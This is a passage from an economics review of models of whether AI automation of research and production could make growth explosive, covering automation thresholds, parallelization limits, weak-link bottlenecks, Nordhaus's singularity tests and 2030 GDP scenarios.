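A single value of λ/β cannot represent an economy in which computer chips improve quickly and most other technologies improve slowly. In *When Does Automating Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, including Korinek, therefore modeled AI software, chip quality and all other technologies separately.

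In their model, the amount of AI labor is the number of chips multiplied by the quality of chips and software. AI labor can do a fraction of the tasks in each kind of research and in producing goods. Better software therefore helps design better chips, which can run more AI researchers. Higher output also pays for more chips. Human researchers do not provide this second kind of feedback, because higher incomes no longer lead to larger populations.

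Growth is hyperbolic if the automated fractions, each multiplied by the strength of its feedback, add up to more than 1. With the January 2026 estimates, the condition is approximately

f_Y + f_S + 5f_H + 0.53f_A > 1

Here f_Y is the fraction of tasks automated in production, f_S in software research, f_H in chip research and f_A in other research. The weights on software and chips are their values of λ/β. The weight on other research is 0.32 divided by labor's share of output, which is 0.6. If only this last kind of research is automated, the formula reduces to Trammell and Korinek's condition λ/(1 − α) > β.

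The table below shows how much automation the calibrated model requires when the same fraction of each listed sector is automated. Davidson and colleagues did not calculate the doubling of growth for the cases where only research is automated.

| Automated sectors | Automation that doubles long-run growth | Automation that makes growth hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | – | about 100% |
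| Chip research | – | 20% |
| Software and chip research | – | 17% |
| Software research and production | 16% | 50% |
| All research and production | 8% | 13% |
| The same, with a fixed resource receiving 10% of income | 9% | 14% |

Automating 8 percent of every sector is enough to double long-run growth, and automating 13 percent makes it hyperbolic. Growth thus responds slowly to automation at first and then very quickly. It need not take off as soon as automation crosses the 13 percent threshold, since the economy may need a long time to approach its new path.

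The low thresholds depend heavily on continued improvements in chips. If chip research stopped producing them, the same formula would put the threshold for the whole economy at about 40 percent. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that transistors may be approaching physical limits. They took their software estimates, which range from 0.83 to 1.3, from fields such as chess programs and computer vision. A separate estimate for leading AI companies ranges from 1.2 to 1.8, but those companies are growing so unevenly that a formula meant for steady growth is hard to apply to them.

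An even more important assumption is that tasks combine in Cobb-Douglas fashion. Very fast progress on 13 percent of tasks can then raise output without limit, even if people do the other 87 percent no faster than before. If tasks are gross complements, the work left to people limits total output, and the thresholds no longer apply. Davidson and colleagues describe their threshold as "strikingly low" and call for more research on how well tasks substitute for one another.

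*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), the later NBER version, returns to this problem and finds that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation elsewhere lead to infinite output within six years. By the January formula, the feedback in this case adds up to about 1.3, which is above the threshold.

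### How far AI already speeds up AI research

AI already contributes to the feedback between software and chips. Google has reportedly used AlphaChip, an AI system that arranges components on a chip, in every generation of its AI chips since 2020, and for a growing share of the layout. Arranging components is only one step in chip design, so this does not show that AI can do close to 20 percent of chip research.

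AI companies expect much more automation soon. Lermen (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted an AI system working as an autonomous research intern by late 2026 and a fully automated research system by 2028. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent probability that AI research would happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028. Both forecasts come from companies that benefit from high expectations, and neither measures how much faster research has become. If they are right, software research would be almost fully automated, which alone would bring the economy close to Davidson and colleagues' threshold. At the lowest software estimate, 0.83, also automating about 3.5 percent of chip research would be enough to reach it.

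But that calculation assumes that any number of AI researchers can work at the same time. Trammell, who now heads economics at the research group Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. However many engineers join a robot factory, they can't double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. AI training runs likewise include computations that have to wait for earlier ones. Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools that let researchers divide up work and combine the results, such as software that coordinates teams of AI agents.

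If parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual conditions for an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automated research may raise the growth rate once, but not indefinitely.

AI agents doing research may be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with the same knowledge and share their records directly. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens the argument for copying the best researcher. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research will probably produce a technological explosion, but that past rates of progress aren't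 enough to predict when. To measure the missing factor, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when additional agents stop helping.

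## Does a long record of steady growth count against the models?

Nearly all the models in the review predict faster growth once machines can do enough of the work. But income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through one major technology after another. A forecaster relying on that record would expect the trend to continue with AI. Trammell and Korinek answered this objection differently in each version of the review. They accept that economic data do not yet show an acceleration.

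### The objection

Charles Jones, the Stanford economist whose 1995 model of research the review uses, describes the record in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a summary by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay, quotes his list of the technologies introduced over that period. In the 1870s, Thomas Edison was just starting to experiment with electric lighting. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, airplanes, antibiotics, semiconductors, personal computers and the internet followed. Many of these transformed the whole economy, and many also automated part of research, for example through better scientific instruments. Yet apparently none changed the long-run growth rate.

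Computers make the objection especially hard to dismiss. A desktop machine now has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. An economist who had foreseen this in 1970 might well have predicted mass unemployment or explosive growth, but growth stayed near 2 percent. All these innovations may even have been necessary to keep it there. Anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain what it will do that earlier technologies did not.

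### Acceleration in the longer record

In February 2023 Trammell and Korinek cited work by Robin Hanson, Michael Kremer and David Roodman on how growth has sped up over much longer periods, and they put the burden of proof on anyone who claims this acceleration has ended. They blamed economists' neglect of explosive growth on a "widespread norm" of modeling growth as constant. They also objected to forecasts that treat AI as one more technology like broadband. Such forecasts rule out from the start that AI could matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to more than 2 percent a year. But grouping AI with the Industrial Revolution is also an assumption, and assigning the burden of proof does not show that growth is likely to accelerate.

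Kremer's work also suggests why growth sped up in the past. In his model, a larger population has more ideas, and better technology supports a larger population, so growth keeps accelerating. Trammell and Korinek pointed out in 2025 that their model of automated production and research has the same structure, with capital in place of people. The feedback broke down when higher incomes stopped leading to larger populations, which may be why growth in the leading economies became steady. Machines could restore the feedback, but only if they did nearly all the work that people did in Kremer's model.

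The October 2023 version compared two graphs on a scale where constant growth is a straight line. American output per person since 1820 is almost straight, while world output per person since 1500 curves upward. Trammell and Korinek concluded that steady growth "is not a fact of nature", though they warned that neither graph reliably predicts the coming decades.

Part of the curve comes from countries industrializing at different times. A country that adopts existing technology raises world growth without acceleration at the frontier, so the second graph is weaker evidence about the richest economies than it first appears. The precedent also covers only one of the two Kaldor facts, steady growth, and not the stable labor share. The labor share of the distant past is hard to estimate, but it shows no clear long-run trend and no fall toward zero.

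### Labor as the bottleneck

By September 2025 Trammell and Korinek were calling constant growth "a recent historical anomaly", and they relied more on explaining it by the shortage of labor that limits output in the standard model. Electricity and computers took over some tasks but left others to people, so labor remained the bottleneck, which full automation would remove.

This is a better answer than the historical one because it identifies what would be new about AI. It also means the steady record cannot settle the matter, since the model predicts steady growth for as long as people have to do some of the work. The past 150 years are consistent with both a future explosion in growth and a future in which automation never gets that far.

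In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (2002), Jones found that 80 percent of recent American growth was explained by rising schooling and research intensity, neither of which can rise forever. A forecast of another century of 2 percent growth therefore needs an explanation too, and AI might be part of it.

### Nordhaus's tests

These arguments show that an acceleration is possible, but not that it is likely or near. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus worked out how economic statistics should change as an economy nears a "singularity", the point after which growth rises sharply, and compared these predictions with actual trends. The version he published in 2021 has six tests. The most basic is whether capital is becoming a gross substitute for labor, and most of the others are for the effects this would have. Nordhaus concluded that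 the singularity "is not near" and placed it after 2100 at the earliest.

Trammell and Korinek accepted this in 2025, adding that one of them was updating the tests and had found no reason to change the conclusions. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, by a team that includes Trammell, now follows 12 indicators covering three of Nordhaus's tests.

| Nordhaus's sign of a singularity | Trammell and Korinek, September 2025 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
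|---|---|---|
| Capital becomes a gross substitute for labor | No | Omitted: hard to measure promptly |
| Productivity growth rises | Growth is not rising | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Modestly, probably for other reasons | Yes: "strong evidence" |
| Capital grows faster than output | – | Omitted: could go either way |
| Information technology's share of capital rises | Not sharply | Yes, for equipment: "mild evidence" |
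| Official statistics miss more productivity growth | – | Omitted: no regular data |

The Stanford team dropped the fourth test because it is inconsistent with the models. If capital can produce everything by itself, output is AK, where A is the level of technology and K is the capital stock. Capital per unit of output is then 1/A, which falls as technology improves.

On 1 July 2026 the team rated six of the 12 indicators neutral, four as mild evidence of a transformation and two as strong evidence. Growth in output, labor productivity and total factor productivity (TFP, the part of output that capital and labor do not explain) was rated neutral. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of business assets made up of software and research. Both were rising long before the current wave of AI. The team compares each indicator with its 2010 level, so a long-running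 rise can count as strong evidence even if it has not sped up. If nothing had changed since 2010, chance alone would put two or three of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong categories. Six are in those categories, but several of them measure the same shift toward software.

Two of the neutral indicators are directly relevant to whether machines are starting to build machines. The team calculates what share of each dollar spent on a product goes to owners of capital, counting every stage of the supply chain. If the share were 100 percent, production would need no human labor. The share in electronics is flat or falling slightly, and the highest share for any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Trammell wrote in a comment on a previous edition of the tracker that there was "still little evidence for a rapid wave of automation" in macroeconomic data.

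Fortune (2026) reported claims in February of a "productivity revival" due to AI. Stephen Brown of the research firm Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter of 2025 while employment in the sector fell. One industry can produce more with fewer workers without changing national growth, and the Stanford team still found no break in national productivity five months later.

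Trammell and Korinek also cite Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), which found that language models had brought only modest productivity gains. This is evidence against large effects so far, but it cannot show what would happen if AI did whole jobs, because the models available at the time mostly helped people with parts of their jobs.

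### Would economic data give any warning?

Trammell and Korinek reply that an acceleration led by automated research would come with "minimal advance warning". While AI was mainly improving AI, the rest of the economy would look normal, and output would jump only once the resulting systems took over other work. Flat productivity figures therefore neither rule out a sudden change nor support one, and a theory that fits ordinary growth until just before the jump is hard to test with growth data.

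Evidence about AI itself can test the case for a research-led acceleration long before national accounts can. Trammell and Korinek cite the evaluation group METR, which found that the length of tasks AI systems can handle was doubling about every seven months. They also estimate that people need roughly 10,000 times less data than AI to learn a comparable skill, a gap that would close in about 13 years if AI's data requirements kept halving every year. If such trends stalled, the case would weaken. It would weaken even more if companies fully automated their AI research and progress did not speed up.

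Rising interest rates could also be an early sign of faster growth. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders should demand higher returns before output rises. By the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's measure, the ten-year American rate after inflation was somewhat high in July 2026, but within its historical range. But rates can rise for many other reasons, and investors may not see faster growth coming.

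The reply about missing warnings applies only to acceleration that starts in research. If automated production came first, machines would replace workers across many industries, and capital's share of income would rise along the supply chain. Nordhaus's tests are a reasonable way to check for that kind of acceleration, and so far they suggest it isn't under way.

### Weak links

Jones accepts that an acceleration is "distinctly possible" but expects "weak links" to slow it. When every part of a process is essential, the worst-performing part limits the whole. Jones's example is that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. The weak-link idea comes from Kremer's O-ring theory of production, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

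Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti estimate how much this matters in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They treat tasks as strong gross complements, with a ρ of about −2.3. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that now receive a share s of income. Their term in the production function then goes to zero, which leaves only the fraction 1 − s of Y^ρ that the other tasks contributed. Output therefore increases by a factor of

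(1 − s)^(1/ρ)

The table applies this formula to three sets of tasks.

| ρ | Software (2% of income) | Half of all labor (33%) | All but 5% of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.3 | × 1.01 | × 1.19 | × 3.6 |
| −1 | × 1.02 | × 1.5 | × 20 |
| −0.33 | × 1.06 | × 3.4 | × 8,000 |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

The middle column is Jones and Tonetti's rough stand-in for all cognitive work. With their value of ρ, infinitely productive AI in every office job would make the economy only 19 percent larger, a one-time gain. This result depends heavily on ρ. With a value closer to zero, the same AI would more than triple output.

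The formula also assumes that no displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If they all found other work at which they were equally useful, the 19 percent could become as much as 79 percent. Trammell and Korinek's task model lets workers move, which is why halving the tasks left to people quadruples output at ρ = −1 instead of doubling it.

Jones's point otherwise holds in their task model, because better machines cannot raise output above a ceiling while people still have to do a fixed fraction of tasks. It is uncertain how soon machines could do the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some of them for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Deciding which matrix to invert is a weaker example, because AI companies are trying to automate that kind of judgment.

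Jones and Tonetti also measured past automation. They estimate that if American firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would not have happened. This fits Trammell and Korinek's suggestion that automating one task after another may have driven growth for a long time. But the measurement is fragile because it relies on ChatGPT's answers about which tasks firms had automated and when. By Jones and Tonetti's main estimate, machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT's answers imply, that minimum drops to 0.1 points.

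They then simulated one future in which machines eventually do every task and another in which people always do 3 percent of tasks. If automation continues along historical lines, growth rises only from 2 to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than on the old trend. The two futures look almost the same for the next 75 years, but growth eventually explodes in the first and falls toward 0.5 percent in the second. If this model is right, even decades more of nearly steady growth would not show which future was coming.

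In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people. This simulation starts with 4.2 percent growth, about twice the actual rate, so it describes the present economy poorly.

Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) argues that weak links account for much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers and executives. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario in another version of Jones and Tonetti's paper. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then because he thinks automation will come earlier. The pace of automation in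 both simulations above is based on the past, so they cannot show whether AI will change that pace.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and Jones worked together on the Anthropic Institute's scenarios of September 2026. Korinek and colleagues set ρ to −1 for tasks, so weak links limit output in all three scenarios. The table shows each scenario's main assumptions and results for 2030.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
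|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where it does | – | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces workers | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | – | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
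| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three assumptions, multiplied together, determine the size of AI's effect. When the productivity gain is expressed in logarithms, as it is in the model, both their product and the effect on GDP are 20 times as large in the extreme scenario as in the modest one. The next two assumptions mainly determine how much of the gain workers receive.

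Even in the extreme scenario, AI is used for only 30 percent of tasks. Growth reaches 15 percent because AI spreads to those tasks within a few years and investment rises with it, so that rate may not last after the transition. Workers outside cognitive occupations do the weak-link tasks, which AI cannot do, and they earn 34 percent more than they would without AI, while cognitive workers earn 11.5 percent less.

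Automated research contributes very little to these results. In the extreme scenario it raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, because research still depends on physical tasks and new ideas take time to accumulate. The model also leaves out the feedback from new ideas to further automation, so it cannot produce a growth explosion. Korinek and colleagues therefore think its estimate of the contribution from automated research is probably a lower bound.

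The three scenarios imply almost the same GDP until mid-2026, and nearly all of the divergence comes after 2027. Today's ordinary growth and productivity figures are therefore consistent with all three. By 2030 the scenarios' annual growth rates differ by 13 percentage points, so the national accounts for the last years of the decade should rule out at least one.
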